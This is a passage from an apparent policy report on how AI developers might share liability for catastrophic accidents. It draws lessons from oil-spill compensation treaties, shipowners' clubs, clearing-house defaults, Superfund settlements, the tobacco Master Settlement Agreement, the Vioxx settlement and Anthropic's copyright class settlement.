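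Above the final limit, the victims bear the loss unless the government steps in. In the nuclear scheme, Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Price-Anderson Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the scheme's third layer, which makes its help sound more certain than it is.

The 2011 disaster at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the Price-Anderson Act would cap liability at $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would pay separate premiums for each of the three. Compensation for almost half the loss would then depend on a vote in Congress. Critics of the act call the cap an unjustified subsidy for this reason, while supporters say victims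 get compensation more reliably than they would from ordinary lawsuits.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar layered scheme for AI, in which the government would pay for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. Trout and colleagues also favour a government backstop. They argue that the government already insures the public informally, since no one would believe a promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help. If the government committed to this in advance, it could charge developers for the cover and require better security in return. They point out that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit, whereas its terrorism insurance programme is purely a subsidy.

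Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public money to cover a private technology's risks when the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines or renewable energy. Tran also points out that an AI disaster may cross borders, while compensation schemes are mostly national. An American backstop might pay nothing to people harmed in Kenya by an American model, even if American developers had contributed to the pool for years.

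## How did rival firms in other industries come to share losses?

American nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents because their licences require it. Tanker owners, oil companies and traders have also agreed to cover losses that a competitor caused, in some cases before any law required it. These firms' reasons for joining are a better guide than the schemes' details to what AI developers might do.

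### Oil tankers

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England and polluted beaches in England and France. Under the law of the time, victims had little hope of full compensation, so governments began work on a treaty. The oil industry moved faster and, in January 1969, drew up the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP), with seven large oil companies closely involved. An owner that joined promised to clean up oil spilled by its own tankers, or to repay a government that did so, and to insure itself for the cost.

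According to ITOPF, the tanker owners' federation that ran TOVALOP, the agreement took full effect in October 1969, once its members had half of the world's tanker tonnage. TOVALOP therefore had a minimum participation rule based on size. A government did not have to prove that the owner was at fault, but a British minister explained that an owner could avoid paying by showing that it had done nothing wrong (Hansard, 1975).

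Under TOVALOP, each tanker owner paid only for its own spills. Rival oil companies began to share losses in 1971 through a contract called CRISTAL, which paid victims when a spill cost more than the tanker's owner had to pay. Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, in the version that applied from 1994, limited the total for one spill, including the owner's share, to about $178 million at 1995 exchange rates. Members split each bill in proportion to the oil they had received the year before. If CRISTAL needed $50 million, a company that had received a tenth of the members' oil paid $5 million.

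The contract made it hard to benefit without paying. CRISTAL paid only if the spilled cargo belonged to a member, or counted as a member's under the contract, so a company that stayed out had no cover for its own shipments. A member could leave with six months' notice but still owed its share for any spill before it left. New members owed nothing for earlier spills, which removed one reason to put off joining.

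TOVALOP and CRISTAL covered most of the tanker industry. The 1977 conference paper *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* put TOVALOP's share of the "Free World" tanker fleet at 98 percent. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* later reported that TOVALOP covered 97 percent of the world's tanker tonnage and CRISTAL covered 80 percent of bulk cargoes.

Tanker owners joined TOVALOP partly to keep their main customers, the oil companies, which had helped to write the agreement. Oil companies that hired tankers wrote TOVALOP membership into their contracts, so an owner outside the agreement could lose business. When TOVALOP expired, Exxon replaced this condition with a requirement that owners belong to ITOPF. The American Club's *Circular No. 2/97* (1997) reproduces the new clause.

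The industry probably also hoped that a working scheme would lead to a milder treaty. This is a guess based on timing, since TOVALOP came ten months before governments adopted their first convention on oil spills. The stated purpose, according to the IOPC Fund's *Report on the Activities of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund* (1996), was to offer similar compensation in countries that had not yet ratified the conventions.

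### How treaties replaced the tanker agreements

The first convention made a tanker's owner liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and required ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have insurance. A second convention set up an international fund to pay victims beyond that limit. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year must pay into the fund at a fixed rate per tonne.

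CRISTAL made the fund easier for oil companies to accept. When a member's cargo caused a spill, CRISTAL refunded what its members had paid to the fund for that spill and spread the cost across all of them. A company that imported mainly into countries that had ratified the treaty was then no worse off than one that avoided them, so it had less reason to lobby against ratification.

Both voluntary agreements ended in February 1997. Their directors thought that the treaties had largely superseded them, and that continuing the agreements could give governments a reason not to ratify newer treaties that were better for victims. A voluntary AI scheme could similarly make a stronger law look unnecessary.

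The newer treaties had a difficult start because of the United States. In 1984 governments agreed on higher limits and set the conditions for entry into force expecting the United States, a huge oil importer, to join. Too few countries ratified the agreements. ECOLEX's *Protocol to amend the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution* lists an American signature on one of them but no ratification. The Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989 ended the remaining hope that the United States would join. Congress passed its own oil pollution law the next year, largely because the treaty would have stopped individual states from making polluters pay more than its limits.

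In 1992 the other governments adopted the same terms with easier conditions for taking effect. The liability treaty now needed four countries with large tanker fleets to join instead of six, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*. IAPH, the ports' association, reports that the fund needed eight countries whose importers together received at least 450 million tons of oil a year. Both agreements took effect in May 1996. To reassure the biggest importers, governments also capped the contributions from any one country's companies at 27.5 percent of the fund's total for the first few years.

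If a deal takes effect only once its members are large enough in total, they don't have to pay while a giant competitor stays out, but that competitor can block the deal by not joining. The tanker countries waited eight years for the United States before going ahead without it.

The new treaties also put pressure on countries that kept the old ones. IMO notes that a ship with only the older insurance certificate could have trouble trading with countries that had adopted the new rules. Once the companies paying into the new fund handled enough oil, its member countries had to leave the old fund, which left fewer and fewer companies to share the old fund's bills. The old fund's treaty lapsed in 2002, when fewer than 25 countries remained.

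IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 member states. The United States is only an observer, and the treaty covers no part of China except Hong Kong. The two countries where most frontier AI developers are based have stayed out of a pool that nearly all other large trading nations have joined. The fund can manage without them because it pays only for damage in member states and collects only from companies that import oil there. Damage from an AI accident would be harder to confine to the countries that had paid for cover.

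American law produced one loss-sharing arrangement of its own. Before entering American waters, larger ships have to prove they could pay for a spill, and a group of shipowners called OPACLUB offered to provide that proof. West P&I's *Notice to Members 1994/1995* describes the terms. Each member put up bank-backed security, which for tankers was $20 per gross ton, up to $20 million for a fleet. OPACLUB would try to recover any payment from the member that caused the spill, and the other members had to cover the rest. This is very close to Friedman's shared residual liability, although OPACLUB guaranteed only about $100 million.

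### What big spills did to the oil fund

The IOPC Fund asks companies for money as claims arise, so their bills vary greatly. Importers in member states owed nothing in 1984 and £78 million in 1993. They mostly paid, and by the end of 1995 the fund had received 98 percent of the contributions due that February. It had more trouble with governments that failed to report how much oil their companies had received, because it needs those figures to bill the companies.

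Large spills led to arguments over the compensation limit. People harmed by the Haven, a tanker lost off Italy in 1991, claimed about £680 million, though some claims were duplicates. The fund said that it and the shipowner could pay at most £42 million in total. An Italian court set the limit at £313 million because the treaty stated it in gold francs, which the court converted at the market price of gold. The fund appealed, and victims were still waiting at the end of 1995.

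Large spills also led governments to raise the limits on compensation. In October 2000, ten months after the Erika broke up off Brittany, they agreed to raise them by about half, according to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). In May 2003, six months after the Prestige sank off Spain, they created an optional extra fund, described in IMO's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation*. Compensation for one spill can now reach about $1 billion in the 34 countries that have joined the extra fund and about $270 million in the other member states.

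The fund's director has recently warned about the "dark fleet" of unsafe and uninsured tankers. If a shipowner has no insurance and cannot pay, the fund covers the whole loss up to its limit, so oil importers pay for damage caused by ships that never joined the insurance system.

### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners insure their liability to others through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The twelve clubs of the International Group compete for members but share each other's large claims. They cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). The table shows how they divide a claim in the current policy year, using figures from the UK P&I Club (2025).

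| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The club that insures the ship |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate contract |

For a $500 million claim, the clubs share $90 million and reinsurers cover most of another $400 million. The clubs also keep some of the reinsured risk through Hydra, a Bermuda company they own. The International Group of P&I Clubs says each club has its own account within Hydra, so one club's money cannot be used to pay another's debts.

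The clubs buy reinsurance together, which lets them offer shipowners far more cover than a single club could afford. AI developers could not copy this part of the arrangement today because insurers will sell them so little cover.

A very large claim makes cover more expensive for everyone. In March 2024 a container ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, and the cost of reinsurance rose for every type of ship the following year, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*. For 2026/27 the clubs raised the rate for container ships by another 15 percent and cut it by 8 percent for tankers carrying crude and other persistent oils. The UK P&I Club attributes the change to recent losses. Adjusting rates by ship type gives careful owners some protection from paying indefinitely for a riskier part of the industry.

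A shipowners' club can ask its members for more money for a policy year until it closes that year's accounts, usually about three years after the year began. An owner that leaves remains liable for these payments for the years in which it was a member, unless it pays a lump sum to be released. CRISTAL's contract had a similar arrangement.

No treaty requires shipowners to join a club, but tanker owners do need insurance that the ship's home country has approved, as Gard's *Risks covered* explains. The clubs are the main source of the certificates. An owner could in principle insure elsewhere, but would have to find an insurer that offered enough cover and that governments would accept.

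The clubs have also used voluntary payments to avoid a change in the law. When governments considered moving more of the cost of spills from oil importers to shipowners, the International Group of P&I Clubs argued there was no good reason to reopen the treaties. Owners of smaller tankers then agreed to repay the oil fund for part of what it spent on their spills. Gard's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006* (2005) explains that this agreement and a companion one were meant to split the total cost equally between shipowners and oil importers over time. Although the industry adopted the agreement voluntarily, individual owners had little choice about joining. According to Skuld's *STOPIA 2006*, the clubs entered nearly all such ships automatically, as a condition of their insurance.

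### Offshore oil

Companies that drill for oil off the British coast guarantee each other's liability for pollution through the Offshore Pollution Liability Association, or OPOL, which is based on a 1974 agreement. Scott sets out the main terms in a presentation to an oil spill conference. Each member accepts liability for pollution from its own facilities, without proof of fault, up to a limit of at least $250 million per incident. It must show that it could pay, for example through insurance, a credit rating or a guarantee from another company. If it fails to pay, the other members must pay instead. OPOL holds no fund for this purpose, so members contribute only after one of them has defaulted.

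Marine Link's *OPOL Appoints Charles Taylor for Administration/Financial Services* (2013) calls OPOL voluntary and reports that every active offshore operator in British waters belonged to it. Scott lists membership as a condition of the operating licence, which would explain why they all joined. OPOL is a private contract, but a company that refuses to sign it cannot drill. Membership also helps a company satisfy the regulator, which requires operators to show that they could pay for a spill.

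OPOL raised its limit from $120 million in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. That disaster cost BP more than $60 billion, so the guarantee would cover less than half a percent of the cost of a similar disaster. Operators may have found it easy to promise to pay for their rivals because the amount is so small.

### Clearing houses

When two firms agree on a trade that they will settle months later, each risks the other going bankrupt first. A clearing house takes over this risk by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Its members deposit money against their own trades, known as margin, and also pay into a shared default fund. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets the order in which a clearing house uses money after a member fails:

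1. The failed member's margin
2. The failed member's contribution to the default fund
3. A set amount of the clearing house's own money
4. The other members' contributions to the default fund

The clearing house may not touch the other members' margin.

In September 2018 the default of a Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, used up the first three layers at Nasdaq Clearing and most of the fourth. He had bet on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) explains that the gap widened by €5.56 in one day, although the biggest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60. Nasdaq had set his margin to cover a change of about €4. He could not pay the extra margin it demanded, and it declared him in default the next morning.

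Nasdaq sold the defaulting trader's positions in an auction to which it invited four members. The sale left a loss of €114 million, according to FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018). Nasdaq paid €7 million of it and the other members paid €107 million. Their shared fund had held €166 million, according to Quartz's *On the anniversary of Lehman’s collapse, a stunning trader default in Norway*.

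Each member then had to put back about 68 percent of its earlier contribution. All had paid by September 17, six days after the default. They had little choice, because Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that members that missed the deadline would have faced default themselves.

This is the clearest example here of competitors paying quickly for a rival's failure. But the market had 166 members, so the average bill was only about €650,000. In the earlier AI example, four developers had to raise $40 billion.

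The members paid, but they were angry. A Citigroup executive complained that the defaulter should have covered the loss, and others at an industry conference thought Nasdaq had invited too few bidders. ICE, a rival clearing house, can use the default fund money of members that refuse to bid before it uses the money of those that do. Nasdaq raised its margins and added about €19 million of its own money, which would be used before the members' money for the next 90 days. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later found serious deficiencies, including margin demands that were too low, and fined Nasdaq SEK 300 million (*Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). An appeal court cut the fine to SEK 250 million.

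### What made firms join?

| Arrangement | What members gained | What staying out cost | Who joined | Effect of a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker agreements, then the oil fund | A predictable way to settle claims | Contracts with oil companies; under the treaties, importers had no choice | Up to 98 percent of tankers; now 123 states | Disputes over the limit, then higher limits |
| Shipowners' clubs | Cover of up to $3.35 billion | Less cover, and difficulty getting certificates | About 90 percent of tonnage | Higher prices for all, then mainly for container ships |
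| OPOL | Quick settlement, and proof for the regulator | Permission to drill | Every active British operator in 2013 | A doubled limit after a disaster elsewhere |
| Nasdaq's clearing house | Protection if a trading partner failed | Direct access to the market | 166 members | A refilled fund, higher margins and a fine |

In all four cases, a firm that refused to join would have lost something it needed for its business. A licence condition backed OPOL, the clearing house controlled access to a market, and tanker owners needed both customers and certificates. Fear of stricter law probably helped to start TOVALOP and the later agreement on small tankers, but charterers and insurers brought in the individual owners. Because all four arrangements formed, we cannot tell from them how often similar pressure fails.

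American AI developers have no operating licence to lose, but they depend on chip suppliers, data centre owners and large customers, any of whom could in theory require them to join a loss-sharing regime. No supplier or customer is known to have done so. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the most likely candidates because they rent computing power to other developers, but they also build their own models, so they could have to pay into any scheme they demanded. Several of the oil companies behind TOVALOP faced a similar conflict because they owned tankers, and they still went ahead, though they had just seen a disaster.

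Fear of stricter law gives AI developers a weaker motive to share losses. Governments were drafting a treaty in 1969, but no comparable measure is close to making AI developers pay for each other's accidents, and hardly anyone in Congress has proposed one.

Shipowners also use their clubs every year to handle claims, and the oil funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978. A pool for AI catastrophes might collect money or promises for decades without paying a claim, as the nuclear one has, so its members would bear the cost every year and might never benefit.

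### Sharing losses without a record of past losses

These industries also knew much more about their losses than AI developers do. By 1995 the oil fund had dealt with claims from 72 incidents and paid out about £116 million, and the clubs can compare types of ship every year. Tran argues that insurance depends on estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it could be, and that for AI both are largely unknown. Even good records do not guarantee good estimates, since Nasdaq had seven years of daily prices and still set the margin too low.

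The tanker agreements suggest a partial way around the problem. CRISTAL and the oil fund charged by the tonne, mostly after a spill had happened, and limited the total, so they never had to estimate how dangerous each company was. Developers could similarly contribute according to their revenue or computing power. But a tanker cannot spill more oil than it carries, which gave governments and oil companies some idea of the worst case when they chose a limit. Nobody can work out a worst case for a frontier model in the same way.

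## How do settlements deal with parties who hold out?

Tanker owners, shipowners and traders shared losses under rules they had accepted beforehand. AI developers have no such rules. If several of them contributed to a disaster, they and the victims would have to negotiate a settlement afterwards, and parties on either side could hold out. A developer could refuse to contribute and hope that the others paid enough to satisfy the victims, while a victim could refuse to give up a legal claim and wait for a better offer than the other victims got.

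When some companies or victims hold out, the other parties become less willing to settle, because companies pay more readily when a payment ends the matter. A settlement is worth much less to a company if other companies can still sue it for more money, or if the victims with the largest claims can still take it to court.

### Five firms and a $100 million bill

When several firms cause a single harm that nobody can easily divide among them, American law often makes them jointly and severally liable. The victim can then collect the full damages from any one of them. A firm that pays more than its share can sue the others for the difference, in what lawyers call a claim for contribution.

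If five equally responsible firms are jointly liable for $100 million and four of them settle for $15 million each, the fifth owes the remaining $40 million. If the fifth could claim contribution, it would recover $5 million from each of the others, and all five would end up paying $20 million. The fifth firm would therefore lose nothing by refusing to settle, while the four that settled early would save nothing and face a second lawsuit.

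Congress changed this for contaminated sites in 1986, when it amended the Superfund law, which makes companies pay for the cleanup. Under the rule, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *The CERCLA Contribution Protection Racket* (2014), a firm that reaches an approved settlement with the federal or a state government is not liable for contribution claims about the matters in that settlement. The settlement reduces what the other firms owe, but only by the amount paid. The fifth firm in the example would therefore owe $40 million and could recover none of it from the four that settled. *CERCLA Settlements, Contribution Protection and Fairness to Non-Settling Responsible Parties* (Hyson, 1999) explains that Congress wanted to induce firms to settle.

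The Superfund rule takes away the bargaining power that the last party to sign has under an all-or-nothing agreement, because the last firm to settle risks paying for everyone else's discount. That firm may still prefer to fight if it expects to win. A firm with a 30 percent chance of losing in court would pay $12 million on average, so it would turn down a $15 million settlement.

Handley (1992) found that the 1986 amendments promoted settlements with the government but also led to more lawsuits between firms that had settled and firms that had not. Firms that had not settled looked for ways around the protection. In a 1993 case summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1993), some of them had spent money on cleanup and argued that their claims to recover it were not claims for contribution, but the court disagreed. In *Akzo Coatings Incorporated v. Aigner Corp*, however, a court let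 most of a claim go ahead because the settlement did not address the work in question. The Supreme Court weakened the protection further in 2007, when it allowed firms that clean up a site voluntarily to sue directly for their costs.

### When the last firm pays too much

The fifth firm would owe $40 million whatever its share of the responsibility. If it was only 5 percent responsible, it would pay eight times its share, and it may have refused to settle because $15 million was already three times its share. If it was 60 percent responsible, it would pay $20 million less than its share and would have benefited from holding out. The rule is hardest on firms with little fault, including small ones that could not afford to take part in the early negotiations.

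The law could instead reduce the remaining bill by the settling firms' share of the responsibility, as American courts do in maritime cases. The firm with 5 percent of the responsibility would then owe $5 million. But the victims would have accepted $60 million for the other 95 percent, so they would be $35 million short. To avoid this shortfall, victims would have to demand more from firms that settle early, and fewer firms would then want to settle early.

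Superfund relies partly on outside review to prevent unfair deals. The US Code requires the government to publish notice of certain settlements at least 30 days before they become final, so that other firms can object, and a court must approve the larger ones. Some critics think this is not enough. The Bloomberg Law article argues that the government should be able to settle only its own claims, not those between private companies.

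Protecting firms that settle can also leave some damage uncompensated. If the fifth firm had only $10 million, the threat of a $40 million bill would put little pressure on it, and $30 million of the damage would go unpaid. Without the settlements, the other four firms would have had to cover that shortfall.

### Cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement

In 1998 four large cigarette manufacturers settled with 46 American states that wanted to recover the cost of treating smokers. The manufacturers accepted limits on their marketing and agreed to pay the states billions of dollars a year indefinitely, in amounts that depended on their sales. In return, the states gave up past and future claims against them. More than 50 other manufacturers joined later. A company that stayed out did not have to make the payments, so it could sell more cheaply, as the NPM Adjustment arbitration panel's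 *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023) explains.

The settlement offset this advantage with a model escrow law for the states to pass. The law required an outside manufacturer to deposit a sum for each cigarette it sold in the state. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the deposits nearly equalled what manufacturers inside the settlement had to pay. The money stayed in escrow for 25 years so that the state could collect if it won a case against the manufacturer. Otherwise, the manufacturer got the money back. A company therefore could not make quick profits from cheap cigarettes and have nothing left to pay a judgment by the time someone sued it.

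The settlement also gave states a reason to enforce their escrow laws. If outsiders took more than two percentage points of the market, and independent economists found that the settlement was a significant factor, the participating manufacturers could pay the states less. A state that had diligently enforced its law kept its full payment, and its share of the cut fell on the states that had not. If ten states with equal shares faced a $100 million cut and nine had enforced their laws, the tenth could lose $100 million instead of $10 million, though never more than its payment for that year.

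All the states passed the law, but the outsiders' market share still grew. A manufacturer could sell in a state for up to 15 months before its deposit was due, then leave and do the same in another state. It could also get most of its deposit back by selling in only a few states, because each state could keep only the fraction that matched its share of the national settlement. A company that deposited $10 million in a state with a 2 percent share could reclaim $9.8 million.

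By 2005 most states had closed this loophole and drawn up lists of approved brands so that they could ban the cigarettes of a company that did not make its deposits.

Joining the settlement did not guarantee that a manufacturer would pay. General Tobacco, the largest manufacturer outside the settlement, joined in 2004 and agreed to make back payments over 12 years for its sales since 1998. It failed to pay in full in 2006, but 42 states agreed to let it keep selling. It continued to miss payments until the states took action against it.

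The settlement never defined "diligently enforced", and manufacturers and states have argued about the phrase ever since. In November 2023, arbitrators were still deciding whether states had enforced their laws properly between 2005 and 2007. Pennsylvania lost $116 million because of its enforcement in 2003, according to the Pennsylvania House Appropriations Committee. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Massachusetts had settled seven years of disputes for $600 million.

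In 2025 Washington state settled with the manufacturers for about $343 million in two deals, according to its Office of the Attorney General. Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal* notes that the second deal covered disputes only up to 2015 and that arbitration over later years would continue. Iowa accused manufacturers in court of conspiring in bad faith to reduce their payments, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

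A similar law for AI could make developers outside a loss-sharing regime set aside about as much as its members pay. It would be harder to enforce because nobody can reliably count downloaded copies of a model the way states can count tax stamps on cigarette packs.

### How Merck got nearly everyone to accept

In November 2007, the drug company Merck offered $4.85 billion to settle claims that its painkiller Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes, but some claimants could hold out. About 47,000 people had cases pending, according to Merck's agreement with leading plaintiffs' lawyers (Merck, 2007). Companies in this position worry that people with weak claims will take the money while those with strong claims go to trial. An earlier breast implant settlement had collapsed because too many plaintiffs opted out, according to a legal blog (Bexis, 2007).

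If a settlement requires every claimant to accept, shrewd claimants may demand extra money for completing the deal, according to a paper by the law professor Howard Erichson that Bexis summarised. Merck instead kept the right to walk away unless at least 85 percent of eligible claimants joined in each of several categories. This is a minimum participation rule that one side can waive. Because up to 15 percent could refuse, no single claimant could demand extra money.

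By mid-2008 more than 97 percent of claimants had enrolled in the Vioxx settlement, and Merck gave up its right to withdraw (Pink Sheet's *Merck to begin making Vioxx payments*). Erichson and Zipursky (2011) report in *Consent versus Closure* that over 99.79 percent of eligible claimants were participating a year after the agreement.

The settlement's administrators used a broader count when they reported to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in July 2010. They said that more than 58,000 people had met the basic conditions and that 51,764 had tried to enrol, so participation was clearly very high. They also said that the programme had resolved almost 100 percent of the claims, but this included claims that people had abandoned or courts had dismissed.

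Many claimants had good reason to accept the settlement. Merck had won against 11 of the 18 plaintiffs whose cases went to trial, and Erichson and Zipursky estimate that a plaintiff had about a one-in-six chance of keeping a verdict after appeals. But the settlement also put pressure on claimants through their lawyers. A lawyer who enrolled even one client had to recommend the offer to all eligible clients and, as far as ethics rules allowed, stop representing any who refused. Those clients would have struggled to find another lawyer who handled Vioxx cases.

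Claimants also had to decide without knowing how much they would get. An administrator gave each of them points based on factors such as the severity of the injury and how long they had taken the drug. The value of a point depended on the total number awarded, and claimants could not withdraw once they had enrolled.

Erichson and Zipursky object that the decision to settle belongs to the client, and that a lawyer who has promised the other side to recommend its offer cannot give independent advice. They sum up the lawyer's message to clients as "Settle or you're fired!" Connecticut's bar association also concluded that the two terms broke its ethics rules. After some lawyers went to court, the parties added a statement that each lawyer should use independent judgment, but kept the terms.

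Defenders of such deals can point to what the Vioxx claimants received. Without high participation, Merck might have offered less or kept fighting every case, and most plaintiffs would probably have got nothing. Erichson and Zipursky accept that both sides had good reasons to settle, but reply that a defendant may want to end nearly all the litigation without needing to, and that a settlement is legitimate only if the claimants really consent. We can't tell from the Vioxx figures how many people would have joined without the pressure, because the participation threshold and the terms for lawyers applied together.

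### Letting a majority decide

Majority votes are another way to deal with claimants who refuse to settle. The American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges that recommends legal reforms, proposed in 2010 letting clients agree in advance to accept a group settlement if a large majority voted for it. The plan's safeguards include informed consent, a suggested review by a neutral outsider and the right to challenge the settlement's fairness in court (Burch 2012). Erichson and Zipursky oppose the plan because clients would give up the decision before seeing an offer. Ethics rules normally require each client to agree in writing after learning the terms.

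Voting can be unfair when claimants have suffered very different losses. Suppose 80 people each lost $10,000 in an accident and another 20 each lost $500,000. The company offers $5 million, split equally, so everyone would get $50,000. The 80 would approve the deal, which pays them five times their losses, and the other 20 would have to accept a tenth of theirs.

Voting works better for government bonds, because everyone who holds the same bond has the same claim for each dollar invested. Many contain a collective action clause, which lets a majority of holders, often 75 percent by value, accept new terms that bind the rest. Investors can read the clause before they buy, so the objection about consent is much weaker.

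Argentina's experience shows what can happen without such clauses. It stopped paying its foreign bonds in 2001, and most of them did not let a majority of bondholders agree to reduce the payments for everyone. In 2005 and 2010, investors holding about 93 percent of the debt exchanged their bonds for new ones worth much less. Several investment funds refused and sued for full payment. An American court barred Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts, and Argentina defaulted again in 2014. Two years later it agreed to pay the four largest holdout funds about $4.65 billion, so they did far better than the investors who had cooperated.

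When Argentina restructured its foreign debt again in 2020, the bonds had collective action clauses. Holders of about 93 percent of the debt agreed to the new terms, almost the same proportion as before, but this time the clauses extended the deal to about 99 percent.

Some clauses still leave room for holdouts. Older clauses had the holders of each bond issue vote separately, so a fund could block the deal for a small issue by buying just over a quarter of it. Newer clauses can let the holders of all the issues vote together. A government can also impose a clause by law, as Greece did in 2012 for bonds it had already sold under Greek law.

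### What Anthropic's copyright settlement does for other developers

A class action settlement can bind people who never signed it. If a court approves the settlement, class members who did not opt out by the deadline lose the claims it covers. Bartz v. Anthropic, in which authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, ended this way in July 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves a settlement under which Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed books before fees and expenses. By April, copyright owners had claimed payment for 91.3 percent of the books. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 books, had arrived on time. The judge rejected nearly all late requests, explaining in one case that a late exit would undermine the settlement's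 finality.

The holdouts are too few to put the settlement at serious risk. Even if the owners of all 1,802 opted-out books sued and won the legal maximum of $150,000 per book, Anthropic would owe them about $270 million, less than a fifth of what it is paying the class. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have already sued, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

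People who stay in the class can still delay payments. Class members are paid only after the time for appeals has passed or any appeal has failed. In August 2026, two groups of lawyers filed appeals over legal fees, and one class member appealed over the settlement itself. Writer Beware thought the first of the fee appeals might not hold up payments but the class member's could.

The settlement ends only part of Anthropic's own legal exposure. Class members gave up claims about Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. They can still sue over what its models produce, over books that are not on the list, and over anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025.

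Anthropic's settlement does not protect other developers. If a rival downloaded the same books, the copyright owners could still sue it. Because each company would be liable for its own copying, Anthropic's payment would probably not reduce what the rival owes, and Anthropic could hardly ask the rival to contribute. The main effect on other developers is that authors negotiating with them can now point to a court-approved price of about $3,000 per book.

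### Harm that several AI developers helped to cause

The outcome would differ if several companies had contributed to the same harm. For example, one developer might publish an AI model, another company might modify it, and a third might run it for the customer whose systems it damages. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would make all three jointly and severally liable if the AI model was defective and each company's conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. The publisher could not avoid liability by blaming changes it should have expected.

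Under the bill, a company that had paid too much could claim contribution from the others in proportion to each one's part in the harm. But the bill does not protect a company that settles from these claims. Some states, including California, have general laws that protect companies that settle in good faith. In a state without such a law, a developer that settled early could still face claims from the others, so it would have reason to wait.

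If a state added protection like Superfund's, developers would have more reason to settle early, but two of the problems in the five-firm example would probably be worse for AI. A foreign developer with few American assets would have little fear of being left with the remaining bill, so victims could go unpaid. It would also be hard to prove how much each model contributed to the harm. A developer with little responsibility might settle for far more than its share because it could not be sure a court would agree with its estimate.

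Joint liability under the Future of Life Institute's bill is also much narrower than Friedman's shared residual liability, because a rival whose model played no part in the harm would owe nothing. A statute that made such rivals liable could, like Superfund, protect those that paid their share promptly and leave the remaining costs to those that refused.

Bankruptcy law would not help uninvolved rivals much either. A court can approve a plan that binds a bankrupt company's creditors even if some of them object. But in 2024, in the case of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled that such a plan generally cannot free other people or companies from victims' claims unless the victims agree. So if rivals offered money to a bankrupt developer's victims in return for protection from lawsuits, any victim who objected could still sue the rivals. Congress has made an exception for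 asbestos cases and could make one for AI.

The table shows whom each device can bind and whether it needs a statute or a court.

| Device | Whom it can bind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for firms that settle | Other liable firms | A statute or a rule made by the courts, and usually official approval of the settlement |
| Escrow payments | Firms outside the settlement that sell in the state | A statute |
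| Participation threshold | Only those who accept the offer | A contract |
| Majority vote | Everyone who agreed to it in advance | A contract; for injured people, probably a change in the rules for lawyers |
| Class settlement | Class members who do not opt out | A court's approval under existing rules |
| Bankruptcy plan | The bankrupt company's creditors | A court's approval; probably a new statute if it is to protect rivals from unwilling victims |

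Developers could use thresholds and majority votes among themselves without waiting for a legislature. The members of a mutual could agree that three quarters of them, weighted by their contributions, can approve a settlement and bill the rest for their share. That would stop one member from blocking a payment to victims, but it would not bind developers that never joined, or the victims themselves, most of whom would have no contract with the developer whose model harmed them.

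## Does sharing losses make companies more careful or less?

Even a loss-sharing scheme that made every developer pay could do harm if it made accidents more likely. Critics expect moral hazard, where a developer takes less care because it bears less of its own losses. Supporters expect the opposite, because a developer that has to pay for its rivals' accidents will watch them and press them to improve, which economists call peer monitoring.

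The moral hazard argument needs three things to be true:

1. Loss sharing lowers what an accident would cost the developer that caused it.
2. That developer weighs the cost when it decides how much to spend on safety.
3. Nobody else, such as an insurer or a regulator, makes it take precautions anyway.

Peer monitoring needs four:

1. A rival's accident would cost a developer enough to be worth preventing.
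2. The developer can find out how careful the rival is.
3. It can do something about a rival that refuses to improve.
4. It uses that power to prevent accidents, and not to hurt a competitor or keep bad news quiet.

Both effects can operate at once. The developer in the earlier example might cause $60 billion of harm but can pay only $20 billion. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, a precaution that halves it prevents $300 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking at a cost of $150 million a year. But it cuts the developer's own expected payments by only $100 million a year, so the developer doesn't take it, even with no loss sharing.

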